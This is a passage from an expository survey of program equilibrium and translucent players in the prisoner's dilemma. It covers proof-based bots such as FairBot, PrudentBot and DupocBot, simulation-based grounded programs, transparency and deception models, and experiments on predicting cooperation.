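FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, because it is easy to prove that such a program will cooperate. It gets 3 points where it could have had 5. Barasz and colleagues consider this a serious fault and propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if an opponent passes two tests:

- there is a proof that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot;
- there is a proof that the opponent defects on DefectBot, the program that always defects.

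An unconditional cooperator fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects on it. FairBot and another PrudentBot both pass both tests. PrudentBot thus gets the same scores as Danielson's reciprocal cooperator, but it checks how the opponent treats a third program instead of working out what the opponent would do if PrudentBot defected. Barasz and colleagues prove that if a program of this general type never considers how its opponent treats anyone else, it can't achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot unless it also cooperates with unconditional cooperators.

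The second test needs stronger axioms than the first. FairBot defects on DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. But if Peano Arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, and FairBot would then cooperate with it. So a proof that FairBot defects has to assume that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so for the second test PrudentBot searches for a proof in Peano Arithmetic with its consistency added as an axiom. If it used plain Peano Arithmetic for both tests, it could no longer cooperate with copies of itself.

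### Proofs of limited length

FairBot, as defined above, can't be run. If there is no proof that the opponent cooperates, its search for one never ends, and no general method can determine that the search will fail. Barasz and colleagues avoid this problem by treating their agents as logical formulas and computing the outcomes indirectly.

A program that has to move must stop searching for proofs at some point. Critch therefore limited FairBot to proofs of at most k characters. He and his colleagues later called this version DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Duclaux and colleagues call it DupocBot.

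```
def dupocbot(opponent):
    if proof_of_length_up_to(k, "opponent cooperates with dupocbot"):
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

If k is too small for any useful proof, two DupocBots defect. Most people expect them to defect for large k too. Critch writes that he had seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists attempt the question, and that all of them, himself included, got it wrong at first. He and his colleagues later asked about 100 computer science students and faculty, who discussed it in small groups for around five minutes. About 95% expected defection.

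The usual reason is that the first program would have to prove that the second proves that the first proves, and so on, which no proof of limited length could contain. But the argument using Ψ contains no such chain, because the sentence refers to itself instead. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let □ₖ mean that a proof of at most k characters exists. Suppose that for all k above some number, the system can prove

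□ₖ p(k) → p(k).

Then for every sufficiently large k, there is a proof of p(k) that is itself no longer than k characters.

Let p(k) be the statement "DupocBot with limit k cooperates with its copy". If a proof of this within the limit exists, DupocBot finds it and cooperates, so the implication holds. By the theorem, such a proof exists once k is large enough, so the two copies cooperate. The proof fits within the limit because its length grows much more slowly than k. It has to mention k, but writing down a billion takes only ten digits. The theorem guarantees that cooperation starts at some value of k but doesn't give that value.

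Two programs can cooperate in this way even if their limits and code differ. Critch calls a program "G-fair" if it cooperates whenever there is a proof that its opponent cooperates and the proof's length is within an allowance that grows with the length of the opponent's code. Any two such programs cooperate if their limits are large enough and the allowance grows fast enough. DupocBot defects against an opponent that would cooperate but whose code is too tangled to analyse within the limit, so programs do better against it if they are easy to understand as well as cooperative.

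The result also holds when the programs act with some randomness. Critch and colleagues describe a program that searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. Two copies of this program both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 90% when q is 95%.

Searching for a proof by going through all possible texts in alphabetical order can be too slow in practice, because the time it takes grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues point out that the programs could try promising proofs first. Two DupocBots would finish in a fraction of a second if the first text each checked were the proof that they cooperate with each other. But this helps only with opponents that the programmer roughly anticipated.

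### Giving the benefit of the doubt

DupocBot seems distrustful because it defects unless it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate. A more trusting design cooperates unless it finds a proof, within its limit, that the opponent will defect. Critch and colleagues call this program CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection", and Duclaux and colleagues call it CupodBot.

```
def cupodbot(opponent):
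    if proof_of_length_up_to(k, "opponent defects on cupodbot"):
        return D
    else:
        return C
```

CupodBot never exploits anyone, because it defects only after proving that the opponent will defect too. Even so, two CupodBots both defect if k is large, and get 1 point each instead of the 3 that two DupocBots each get. The reasoning is the same as for two DupocBots, with defection in place of cooperation. A proof that CupodBot defects against its copy would make it defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

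Critch and colleagues suggest that something similar could happen to human institutions. Two organisations might be cooperating mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict its behaviour. If each would defect once it could confidently predict that the other will, becoming more open could set off a self-fulfilling prophecy of defection. The researchers advise institutions to move towards policies like DupocBot's before revealing their inner workings.

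They also sketch how two institutions with such policies could start cooperating. Inspectors from each would examine the other's rules, culture and staff. Both sides would then sign a document, with the findings attached, predicting that they will cooperate. This works only because each institution already has a policy of cooperating once it knows the other will, and the document gives both that knowledge. The document is not a contract and adds no penalties. It is an open question whether organisations are predictable enough for this, since the theorem concerns programs that follow their code exactly.

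Another program designed by Critch and colleagues defects if it finds a proof of the statement "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, with a large enough limit, it defects against every program, even though the rule looks like a sensible precaution against exploitation and Critch and colleagues stated that it would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. In logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false. A proof that this program defects would therefore also prove the statement it is looking for, whatever the opponent does, and so make it defect. Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists.

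### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot defects on CupodBot while CupodBot cooperates, but they could not prove it. The two programs look identical except that cooperation and defection are swapped, which suggests that they should make opposite moves. DupocBot is unexploitable, so it would have to be the one that defects. This argument was incomplete because both programs use the same proof checker, and nothing guaranteed that it would treat statements about cooperation and defection alike. A proof about one move might be a few characters longer than the matching proof about the other.

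Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap in 2026 by specifying a proof system that does treat them alike. The system is Peano Arithmetic with two extra symbols, one for each move, and an axiom stating that one of them stands for 0 and the other for 1, without fixing which. They measure a proof's length by the number of symbols in it. Exchanging the two move symbols throughout a valid proof, which they call "transposition", gives another valid proof of the same length. They also had to choose the names that proofs use for programs so that transposing DupocBot's name gives CupodBot's.

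The outcome then follows in a few steps.

1. DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with DupocBot.
2. CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects on CupodBot.
3. Transposing the statement in step 1 gives the statement in step 2. Both programs have the same limit, so either both searches succeed or both fail.
4. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect. But DupocBot would have proved that CupodBot cooperates, and the system proves only true statements, so this is impossible.
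5. Both searches therefore fail. DupocBot defects, CupodBot cooperates, and they get 5 points and 0.

This holds for every value of k, however small. It also means that DupocBot can never prove that CupodBot cooperates with it, even though CupodBot does, because every proof is longer than DupocBot's limit.

The scores for the two programs, with large k and the row program's score first, are as follows.

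| | DupocBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|
| DupocBot | 3, 3 | 5, 0 |
| CupodBot | 0, 5 | 1, 1 |

A player who has to submit one of these programs does better with DupocBot whatever the other player submits. Unlike the dominant choice in the prisoner's dilemma itself, this one leads both players to cooperate.

Arguments of this kind are easy to get wrong, so Duclaux and colleagues wrote theirs in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. They designed the definitions and the statements to be proved, and language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines over about two months. A reader who trusts the kernel and the underlying logic library needs to check only that ten basic definitions mean what they should. According to Duclaux and colleagues, nobody had formalised the theory for proofs of limited length before, though a 2026 project had formalised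 the version without that limit.

Critch's theorem requires that a system can verify its own proofs without too much extra length. He assumed that the extra length is at most proportional to the length of the original proof. About 96,000 lines of the Lean version prove a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16. The Lean version also shows that this bound is enough for the theorem.

### Proving that a search fails

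The formalisation covers twelve programs, which make 78 pairings, including each program against itself. Duclaux and colleagues settled 69 of them. The other nine depend on how long a proof must be to show that some other search will fail.

Such a proof can be longer than the limit on the search it describes. Consider a program that looks for a proof, of up to k characters, that it defects on its own copy. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proven statement would be false. So the program defects, yet no proof of up to k characters shows that it does.

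The bounded version of PrudentBot has this problem. To cooperate with DupocBot, it has to prove that DupocBot defects on DefectBot, which means proving that DupocBot's search fails. If all the searches have the same limit, a proof about a search of length k must fit into k characters. Nobody knows whether it can, and an answer would settle an open question in logic about how briefly a system can prove that it has no short contradictions. PrudentBot cooperates with DupocBot and with its own copies if the proof fits, and defects on both otherwise.

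Barasz and colleagues wrote that, with the right parameters, all their theorems would hold for programs with limits. Critch and colleagues were less sure that existing results in logic were enough to show this. The unlimited PrudentBot avoids the difficulty by adding an axiom, but when proof length is limited, the only remedy is to give the second test a longer limit. So far, DupocBot has been proved to cooperate with itself, but a PrudentBot with a single limit has not, so a program designed to exploit unconditional cooperators may lose cooperation with more useful partners.

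### Simulation that is certain to stop

The other way to avoid the regress does not require logic. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) describes the "ε-grounded FairBot" that he introduced in 2019. It cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates its opponent's play against it and copies the simulated move.

```
def grounded(opponent):
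    if random() < epsilon:
        return C
    else:
        return opponent(grounded)
```

When two copies meet, each may start a simulation of the other, which may start another simulation, and so on. At every level, the program cooperates outright with probability ε, which ends the chain. The probability that the chain is still going after n levels is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. On average it contains 1/ε programs, counting the one that started it, or 20 programs if ε is 5%.

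Two copies always cooperate, because the last program in the chain cooperates outright and each program above it copies the move of the one below. The small probability ε is needed to stop the chain, but it adds no randomness to the result. Only one of the two programs needs a positive ε, since a pure simulator will then eventually reach a simulated opponent that cooperates outright.

Against a program that always defects, the grounded program cooperates with probability ε and otherwise copies the defection. The defector's expected score is

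5ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε,

and the grounded program's is 1 − ε. With ε at 5%, the scores are 1.2 and 0.95. The grounded program is therefore slightly exploitable, unlike FairBot. But a player facing it gets 3 points by cooperating, which is more than 1 + 4ε as long as ε is less than one half.

An opponent could also randomise. If it cooperates with probability c, the grounded program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)c, because it copies a separate simulated run. The opponent's expected score is then

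1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)c − (1 − ε)c².

| Opponent's chance of cooperating | Its score if ε = 0.1 | Its score if ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.40 | 2.60 |
| 50% | 2.43 | 2.95 |
| 80% | 2.82 | 3.02 |
| 100% | 3.00 | 3.00 |

If ε is 0.4, always cooperating is better than always defecting, but cooperating 80% of the time is slightly better still. With the standard payoffs, always cooperating is the best reply only if ε is at most one third. Oesterheld gives a limit of two thirds because he uses a game in which defecting on a cooperator earns 4 points. A small ε is safer with either set of payoffs, and its only drawback is longer chains of simulations.

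The grounded program treats any two opponents with the same policy alike, even if their code differs. It also works on opponents that nobody can analyse. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, see this as its main practical advantage over searching for proofs, because it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network, but running the network is easy. Like FairBot, however, the grounded program cooperates with unconditional cooperators.

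### Which of these programs cooperate with one another

If every designer picked a different method and the resulting programs failed to cooperate with each other, they would be little better than CliqueBot. Oesterheld checked whether this happens with four programs: FairBot, PrudentBot, the grounded program, and CIMCIC, a relative of FairBot. CIMCIC comes from Critch and colleagues and cooperates if it can prove the statement "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates".

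All four programs cooperate with one another after one adjustment to PrudentBot. In each pairing, neither player can gain by submitting a different program, as long as ε is small enough given the payoffs. CliqueBot and each of the four defect against each other.

FairBot and the grounded program cooperate with each other despite their very different methods. The grounded program either cooperates outright or copies FairBot's move, so it always cooperates if FairBot does. A proof that the grounded program cooperates would make FairBot cooperate, which would make the grounded program cooperate. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, so both cooperate, just as FairBot does with a copy of itself.

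PrudentBot needs the adjustment because the original version requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and the grounded program occasionally cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld's version requires only a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with a probability of at least θ. PrudentBot and the grounded program then cooperate with each other if θ is no higher than 1 − ε. If ε is 5%, a PrudentBot that requires 99% will defect, and the grounded program will cooperate with it only 5% of the time. The two designers therefore need to choose compatible values of θ and ε, but they don't need to write identical programs.

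Oesterheld mostly ignores limits on the length of proofs. With limits, DupocBot and CIMCIC still cooperate with each other, but whether PrudentBot cooperates with either of them depends on the open question about proving that searches fail.

### More than two players

Simulation becomes harder with more players. Suppose three players submit programs that cooperate outright with probability ε and otherwise simulate both of the others. If ε is 10%, each program starts 1.8 simulations on average, each of those starts another 1.8, and the average total grows without limit. Cooper and colleagues show that the probability of ever finishing is at most ε/(1 − ε), which is one in nine here.

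Simulating one other player at random avoids the explosion, and it works in a three-player version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a player can punish only by defecting against everybody. It fails if a punishment has to target the culprit. Suppose the first player can respond to a defection by taking points from either the second player or the third. Her program simulates the second player, who defects. But the second player may have defected only because his program simulated the third player, who defected, so she can't tell whom to punish.

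Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the first number on the list is below ε, the program moves without simulating anybody. Otherwise it simulates all the players on shorter versions of the list, made by removing numbers from the front. Every simulated program has a lower count than the program that started it, so the simulations can't nest deeper than the original count. The simulated moves form a history, like that of a repeated game, which shows who defected first.

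With a shared list, such programs can sustain any outcome that gives every player more than the minimax payoff. This is nearly everything that Tennenholtz's text-comparing programs achieve, without their sensitivity to wording. The programs are certain to finish, but if ε is small, their expected running time is infinite because they repeat the same simulations many times. Storing and reusing each result makes the expected running time finite.

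Without a shared list, each program has to use its own random numbers, and simulation can no longer sustain every such outcome. Sometimes running more simulations helps. Suppose a first player has $3 and can keep it or send it to a second player, who receives double. He can then be fair, returning $4 and keeping $2, or be greedy and keep all $6. If her program simulates his once and sends the money if he is fair, he gains by occasionally being greedy. Being greedy 10% of the time brings him an average of $2.16, compared with $2 for always being fair. If her program simulates his twice and sends the money only if he is fair both times, the same plan brings him an average of $1.94, and he does best by always being fair.

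In other games no number of simulations is enough. Cooper and colleagues describe three numbered pirates who divide 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and the others get nothing. If more than one defects, only the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each. One lawyer can't stop a defector, but any two pirates can do so by each hiring one, and then all three pirates get 9.

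Suppose the first pirate's program defects three quarters of the time. Even if the other two punish her by defecting, she still gets 14 pieces whenever she defects, so she averages at least 10.5, more than the 10 she would get from cooperating. Lawyers would work only if both of the others noticed the defection at the same time, and programs with separate random numbers can't coordinate on this.

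Cooper and colleagues prove that no programs can make all three pirates cooperate if the programs use the other players' code only by running it and don't deliberately run forever. Every such program has a random depth, which is the number of levels of simulation below it. It can detect a defection only if its depth is greater than the depth at which the other program defected.

Let L be the deepest level that the first pirate's program reaches at least three quarters of the time, and suppose she defects whenever it reaches L or deeper. To deter her, the second pirate's program must reach level L + 1 or deeper at least three quarters of the time. But he could then defect whenever his program goes that deep. To deter him, her program would have to go deeper than L + 1 at least three quarters of the time. It does not deter him, because L is the deepest level it reaches that often.

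Programs that compare texts can sustain the even split, because each pirate's minimax payoff is at most 9. This method is fragile, but simulation with separate random numbers can't sustain the even split in this game. Cooper and colleagues leave open exactly which outcomes such simulation can sustain.

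## When the reading is imperfect or can be fooled

A program that receives its opponent's code has everything it needs to predict the opponent's move, even if the analysis is hard. Most agents have far less to go on, such as a negotiator who notices a hesitation or a company that hears a rumour about a rival's plans, and they may draw the wrong conclusion. Cooperation can still be worthwhile. The accuracy needed depends on the payoffs and on how easily a defector can pass for a cooperator.

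### Players whose plans may leak

Halpern and Pass introduce translucent players with the example of two firms that each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a firm a small reward r, and being sued costs it a large penalty p. Each firm gains r by suing, whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. But each firm has to discuss its decision with its board, and the decision may leak. Suppose a firm believes there is a probability ε that its rival would hear of its decision to sue and then sue too. Suing gains the firm r and costs it pε on average, so it should not sue if pε is greater than r. If the reward is $1 million and the penalty $20 million, any leak probability above 5% is enough to deter it. Halpern and Pass remark that two countries might both benefit from spying on each other.

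In ordinary game theory, a player is rational if no other strategy would do better against what he believes the others are doing. These beliefs stay the same while he compares his options. Halpern and Pass let them change. Their model includes a "closest-state function", which gives the situation that would result if a player switched strategies and everyone finished reacting. Let s be the strategy he intends to play and μ his beliefs about the others' moves if he keeps to it. Let μ′ be his beliefs about their moves if he switched to s′. He is rational if, for every alternative s′,

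u(s, μ) ≥ u(s′, μ′),

where u is his expected payoff. If μ′ is always the same as μ, the players are opaque and this is the ordinary condition.

Unlike players in Tennenholtz's program games, the players here don't need to know each other's programs. They also don't have to specify in advance how they would respond to one another. An approach from the 1960s required this, which led to rules for responding to strategies, rules for responding to those rules, and so on without end.

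By itself, the condition rules out very little, because a player may believe almost anything about how others would react. Halpern and Pass work out which strategies remain if everyone is rational, everyone believes that the others would still be rational even if he switched strategy, and so on. A strategy is minimax dominated if the most it can bring is less than the least that some other strategy can bring. The strategies that remain are those left after repeatedly removing minimax dominated ones until none are left to remove. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation can bring as much as 3 points and defection as little as 1, so neither is minimax dominated. To work out when a player should cooperate, one has to specify how likely he thinks detection is.

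### How likely detection must be

In *Translucent Players*, Capraro and Halpern (2016) consider a player who intends to cooperate but could switch to defection. He believes that, with probability d, the other player would notice the switch and defect too.

Suppose he is sure that she will cooperate if she notices nothing. With the standard payoffs, cooperating earns him 3 points. Defecting earns him 5 if she doesn't notice and 1 if she does, which averages 5 − 4d, where d is the chance that she notices. He should cooperate if d is at least one half.

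Now suppose he thinks she will cooperate only with probability c. Cooperating brings him 3c on average. If he defects, she cooperates only if she was going to and doesn't notice, which has probability (1 − d)c, so he averages 1 + 4(1 − d)c. Cooperating is at least as good if

d ≥ (1 + c)/(4c).

| Chance that she means to cooperate | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 80% | 56% |
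| 60% | 67% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 40% | 88% |
| 33.3% | 100% |

If he thinks the chance that she will cooperate is less than one third, he should defect even if she is certain to notice. By being detected, he can lose only the cooperation he would otherwise have had, and if she was going to defect anyway, he loses a point by cooperating.

The longer version of *Translucent Players*, by Capraro and Halpern (2018), also examines which patterns of play are stable when everyone's beliefs about how often others cooperate are correct. With the standard payoffs, play is stable by their test only when both players always defect or each cooperates at least a third of the time. A player who is certain that the other will defect won't cooperate, because he gets 0 by cooperating and at least 1 by defecting, whatever he believes about detection.

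The model assumes that the player starts out intending to cooperate, so deciding to defect is a change of mind that the opponent might notice. Capraro and Halpern defend this assumption with experiments in which people who had to decide quickly cooperated more, which suggests that cooperation is a habit. But a 2017 replication in 21 laboratories found almost no effect of time pressure, so this support is now weak.

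### How the model fits experiments

Capraro and Halpern compare the model with experiments on four games.

| Game | Rules | What experiments find |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each player can pay a cost to give the other a larger benefit | More cooperation if the benefit is larger or the cost smaller |
| Traveller's dilemma | Two people claim compensation for identical luggage. Both get the lower claim, plus a bonus for whoever made it and minus an equal penalty for the other | Lower claims if the bonus is larger |
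| Public goods game | Each player can put money into a pool, which grows by a fixed factor and goes to all players in equal shares | More contributions if each dollar returns more, or if there are more players |
| Price competition | Firms name prices, and the cheapest takes the whole market | Less cooperation if there are more firms or the lowest permitted price is higher |

The model predicts all of these effects, including the opposite effects of group size in the last two games. Suppose that in the public goods game each dollar in the pool returns 50 cents to every player. A player believes that each of the others has a one in two chance of contributing, and a one in two chance of noticing if he keeps his dollar. Keeping it saves him 50 cents. But for each other player, there is a one in four chance that she would have contributed and now won't, which costs him 12.5 cents on average.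 With four or more others, he should contribute.

In price competition, a single low price ruins everyone else's plan to charge a high price. If each rival independently keeps to the high price with probability 90%, the plan works 90% of the time with one rival but only 39% with nine.

These predictions give the direction of each effect but not its size. They follow if people's beliefs about detection and about other people's cooperation vary over the whole range from 0 to 1. Capraro and Halpern call for experiments to measure these beliefs, which nobody had measured when they wrote.

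A more basic difficulty is that the players in most of these experiments are strangers who meet only through a computer, so they have no cues to read. Capraro and Halpern answer that people bring beliefs from everyday life into the laboratory, where those beliefs no longer apply. People do overestimate how well others can read them, and liars think their lies are easier to detect than they are. Capraro and Halpern also cite studies in which pictures of watching eyes made people more generous, but two meta-analyses in 2017 found no such effect.

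The model also explains a puzzling result by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky. In their experiment, 37% of people cooperated in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma when they didn't know the other player's choice, but only about 10% did once they knew it. A player who already knows the other's choice needn't worry that she will notice his defection and change her choice.

Some rival explanations do worse. One holds that people make random errors, but less often make errors that would lose them more. It implies that fewer than half will cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but nearly 80% did in an experiment where the benefit was ten times the cost. However, a model by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, in which people care about the total payoff and about whoever is worst off, also predicts all the effects in the table.

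Capraro and Halpern use a choice between taking money from a stranger and giving the stranger the same amount to distinguish the two models. About one person in six strictly prefers to give. Charness and Rabin's model can't account for this, while a translucent player might give because he expects his friends to find out and approve. This explanation depends on an extra assumption about what friends approve of, which could be adjusted to fit almost any generous act. Capraro and Halpern think several factors probably contribute to cooperation.

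### Programs that receive only a belief

A translucent player's leak exists only in his beliefs, whereas Duclaux and colleagues make imperfect reading part of the game. Each program receives a belief about its opponent, which assigns a probability to every program the opponent might have submitted. A rule called a transparency map determines this belief from the program the opponent actually submitted. If the map always assigns probability 1 to the right program, the players are fully transparent to each other. If it produces the same belief whatever the opponent submits, the programs learn nothing and the players are playing the ordinary game.

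A program designed to read code needs a way to act on a belief about which opponent it faces. Duclaux and colleagues have it work out what it would do if it were certain of facing each possible opponent. It then adds up the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches a fixed level, which they call its caution. DupocBot, for example, cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will. Given a 70% probability of facing another DupocBot and a 30% probability of facing an unconditional defector, it cooperates if its caution is 0.6 and defects if its caution is 0.8.

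DupocBot becomes exploitable in this setting, because its proofs are about opponents it might be facing. If its caution is 0.6 and the opponent turns out to be the defector, DupocBot gets 0.

### Changes that the other player cannot see

Some kinds of information do not change the equilibrium, however detailed they are. By the theorem mentioned earlier, only the base game's equilibria remain if neither player randomises and each could swap his program for a lookalike that makes any move he wants. Duclaux and colleagues call these swaps "undetectable deviations". When programs receive beliefs, a lookalike is a program that gives the opponent's program the same belief as the original would.

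Suppose two programs are in equilibrium, but one player's move isn't his best reply to the other's move. He could then submit a lookalike program that makes the best reply. The opponent's program would receive the same belief and make the same move, so the player who switched would gain, which contradicts the equilibrium. Each move must therefore be a best reply to the other, which in the prisoner's dilemma means that both players defect. The argument works for each player separately, so a player who has undetectable deviations defects in any such equilibrium even if his opponent has none.

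This is why black-box testing, which means running a program on chosen inputs without seeing its code, tells the tester nothing about how a program that recognises the tests will behave elsewhere. But suppose she runs his program once, in a test that looks exactly like the real game, and cooperates only if it cooperated. A program that defects with probability p does so in both. It passes the test with probability 1 − p and then averages 3 + 2p, because it gains 2 points whenever it defects. If it fails, she defects, and it averages p. Its expected score is

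(1 − p)(3 + 2p) + p² = 3 − p − p²,

so any chance of defecting lowers his score, and a single test is enough to deter him.

### Transparency and cooperation in simulations

Most real information lies between these extremes. To see how much is enough, Duclaux and colleagues ran simulations in which the eight kinds of program from their full-transparency experiment had different amounts of information. The programs played a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3 for defecting on a cooperator, 2 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating with a defector.

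Transparency, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the average share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three yes-or-no answers, so a transparency of 0.5 gives as much information as one and a half answers. A program's belief gave the most weight to the opponents most similar to the real one. In one set of simulations, programs counted as similar if they made the same moves against most opponents, and in the other if their code had a similar structure.

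The modellers varied transparency in steps of 0.01 and gave all programs the same level of caution. They calculated the equilibria for each combination of transparency and caution. They also started populations with random mixtures of the eight programs and let the programs that scored above average multiply. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium for each level of caution from 0.5 upwards.

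| Caution | Transparency needed, similarity of moves | Transparency needed, similarity of code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at these thresholds was abrupt. With a caution of 0.8 and information about moves, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 led to mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation became possible, and every simulated population reached it, even though mutual defection was still an equilibrium. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled among four programs and both players cooperated about 20% of the time.

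More cautious programs need more information before they cooperate, and programs that demand certainty need complete information. Information about code was more useful than the same amount about moves when caution was low, but less useful when caution was 0.8 or 0.9. The usefulness of information therefore depends on which programs it helps to tell apart, as well as how much of it there is.

The exact thresholds depend on the open question of whether a program can prove, within its own limit, that another program's search fails. The figures above assume it can't. If it can, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but at the higher levels of caution it also appears in some ranges of low transparency, with gaps in between. The results also depend on which programs are included. None of the eight was included to look like another. If every program had lookalikes that could make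 any move, the theorem on undetectable deviations would apply and cooperation would disappear.

### Copying the sign of a cooperator

Outside such simulations, defectors benefit from looking like cooperators. Suppose everyone in a population defects and earns 1 point a game. A few newcomers then start showing a new sign. They cooperate with anyone who shows it and defect on everyone else. If they make up a share m of the population, they average 1 + 2m points while the others still earn 1, so they spread. The economist Arthur Robson described this process in 1990 and called the sign a "secret handshake". Biologists call a similar idea the green-beard effect, after Richard Dawkins's example of a gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help others who have one.

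The newcomers' success doesn't last in the prisoner's dilemma. A defector who copies their sign gets 5 from each newcomer and 1 from everyone else, an average of 1 + 4m, where m is the newcomers' share of the population. If that share is a tenth, the newcomers earn 1.2 and the first impostor earns 1.4. Impostors multiply until the sign no longer identifies cooperators and everyone defects again, although another group could then start over with a new sign.

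Robson's handshake has a lasting effect in games where cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator. If defecting on a cooperator earned 2 points instead of 5, mutual cooperation and mutual defection would both be equilibria of the ordinary game. The handshake could then move a population from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, and an impostor who defected on people who trusted him would earn one point less than if he had cooperated.

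CliqueBot avoids impostors differently, by cooperating only with programs whose complete text matches its own. A program that copies the whole text also copies that policy. A handshake is easier to fake because an agent can learn it without adopting the policy that goes with it.

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions within Reason* (1988) that emotions such as guilt and sympathy make people cooperate even when defecting would benefit them more, and that these emotions are hard to fake because they show in the face and voice, which people control poorly. If these signs were perfectly reliable, cooperators would deal only with each other and defectors would die out, but cooperators would die out if defectors could copy the signs perfectly.

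Frank thought the truth lay in between, because telling real cooperators from imitators takes effort. With the standard payoffs, suppose a cooperator can be certain of finding another cooperator if she gives up 0.6 points to check. She then gets 3 − 0.6 = 2.4. If she instead deals with whomever she meets, she averages 3h, where h is the share of cooperators in the population. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if h is below 80%. When cooperators are rarer than this, they check and earn 2.4, while defectors are left with each other and earn 1, so cooperation spreads. When cooperators are more common, they stop checking and earn less than defectors, so cooperation declines. The population settles near 80% cooperators, and defectors survive because they are too rare to be worth checking for.

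### When showing, reading and deceiving have a price

Frank's defectors vary only in number. Yuval Heller and Erik Mohlin (2019) let the ability to deceive evolve as well. In their model, each individual has preferences and a level of cognitive sophistication, and higher levels subtract more from the individual's payoff. In some meetings, the more sophisticated individual deceives the other about his own preferences and intentions. In the rest, each sees the other's preferences correctly. Heller and Mohlin find that essentially only efficient outcomes, those with the highest total payoff, can be stable. Under some further assumptions, such an outcome is stable if the gain from deviating from it is less than the "effective cost" of deception, which takes into account how often deception works.

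In the prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs, a deceiver gains 2 points by defecting on someone who expects cooperation. If the ability to deceive lowers his score by 0.6 points a game and deception works a quarter of the time, his average gain of 0.5 points is less than that loss, so cooperation is safe. If deception works half the time, his average gain is 1 point and deceivers spread. Increasing the loss or making deception less reliable can therefore protect cooperation even if some deception still succeeds.

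Sending honest signals and being able to read them may also require giving up some payoff. Rtischev (2012), in *Evolution of mindsight, transparency and rule-rationality*, models leaders, who move first, and responders, who reply. A leader can give up a little payoff to gain "mindsight", the ability to see how a transparent responder decides, and a responder can give up a little to be transparent. Responders either choose the best reply at the time or follow the rule that would be most profitable if leaders knew about it.

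Rtischev uses the ultimatum game as one example. Suppose a leader divides 10 points, giving each player at least 1, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. A responder who chooses the best reply once the offer is made accepts 1 point. The responder's most profitable rule is to refuse anything less than 9, because a leader who sees the rule will offer 9.

Earlier models assumed that showing and reading preferences did not reduce payoffs, and found that everyone would end up following such rules. Even small reductions change this result. If all responders were transparent and followed the rule, leaders could earn more by assuming this than by using mindsight to check. Once no leader was looking, responders could earn more by not being transparent, and those who no longer showed the rule would have no reason to follow it. Rtischev proves that only one uniform population is stable, in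 which no leader can read, no responder can be read, and responders choose the best reply at the time.

If reading reduces payoffs by a small enough amount, however, mixed populations can cycle forever. In the example above, suppose that mindsight and transparency each reduce a player's payoff by 0.4 points. The population then cycles around a point where 5% of leaders can read responders and 95% of responders are transparent. There, a transparent responder earns 9 − 0.4 = 8.6. An opaque one earns 9 from the leaders who can't read and 1 from those who can, which also averages 8.6. A small number of readers is enough to keep most responders honest about how they decide, because the other leaders assume that responders have the rule, and responders who secretly lack it risk meeting a reader.

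### Can people tell who will cooperate?

Frank's account depends on people being able to recognise cooperators, which he tested with Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan in 1993. Strangers talked in groups of three for half an hour. Each then privately played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two and predicted what the other two would choose.

Of all the choices, 73.7% were cooperative and 26.3% were defections. Participants were right 80.7% of the time when they predicted cooperation and 56.8% of the time when they predicted defection. Random predictions of defection would have been right only 26.3% of the time, less than half as often.

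| | Other player cooperated | Other player defected |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cooperation | 656 | 157 |
| Predicted defection | 81 | 106 |

The participants' predictions were right 76.2% of the time, but predicting cooperation every time would have been right 73.7% of the time. They could tell cooperators from defectors to some extent, yet they expected cooperation from about 60% of those who went on to defect.

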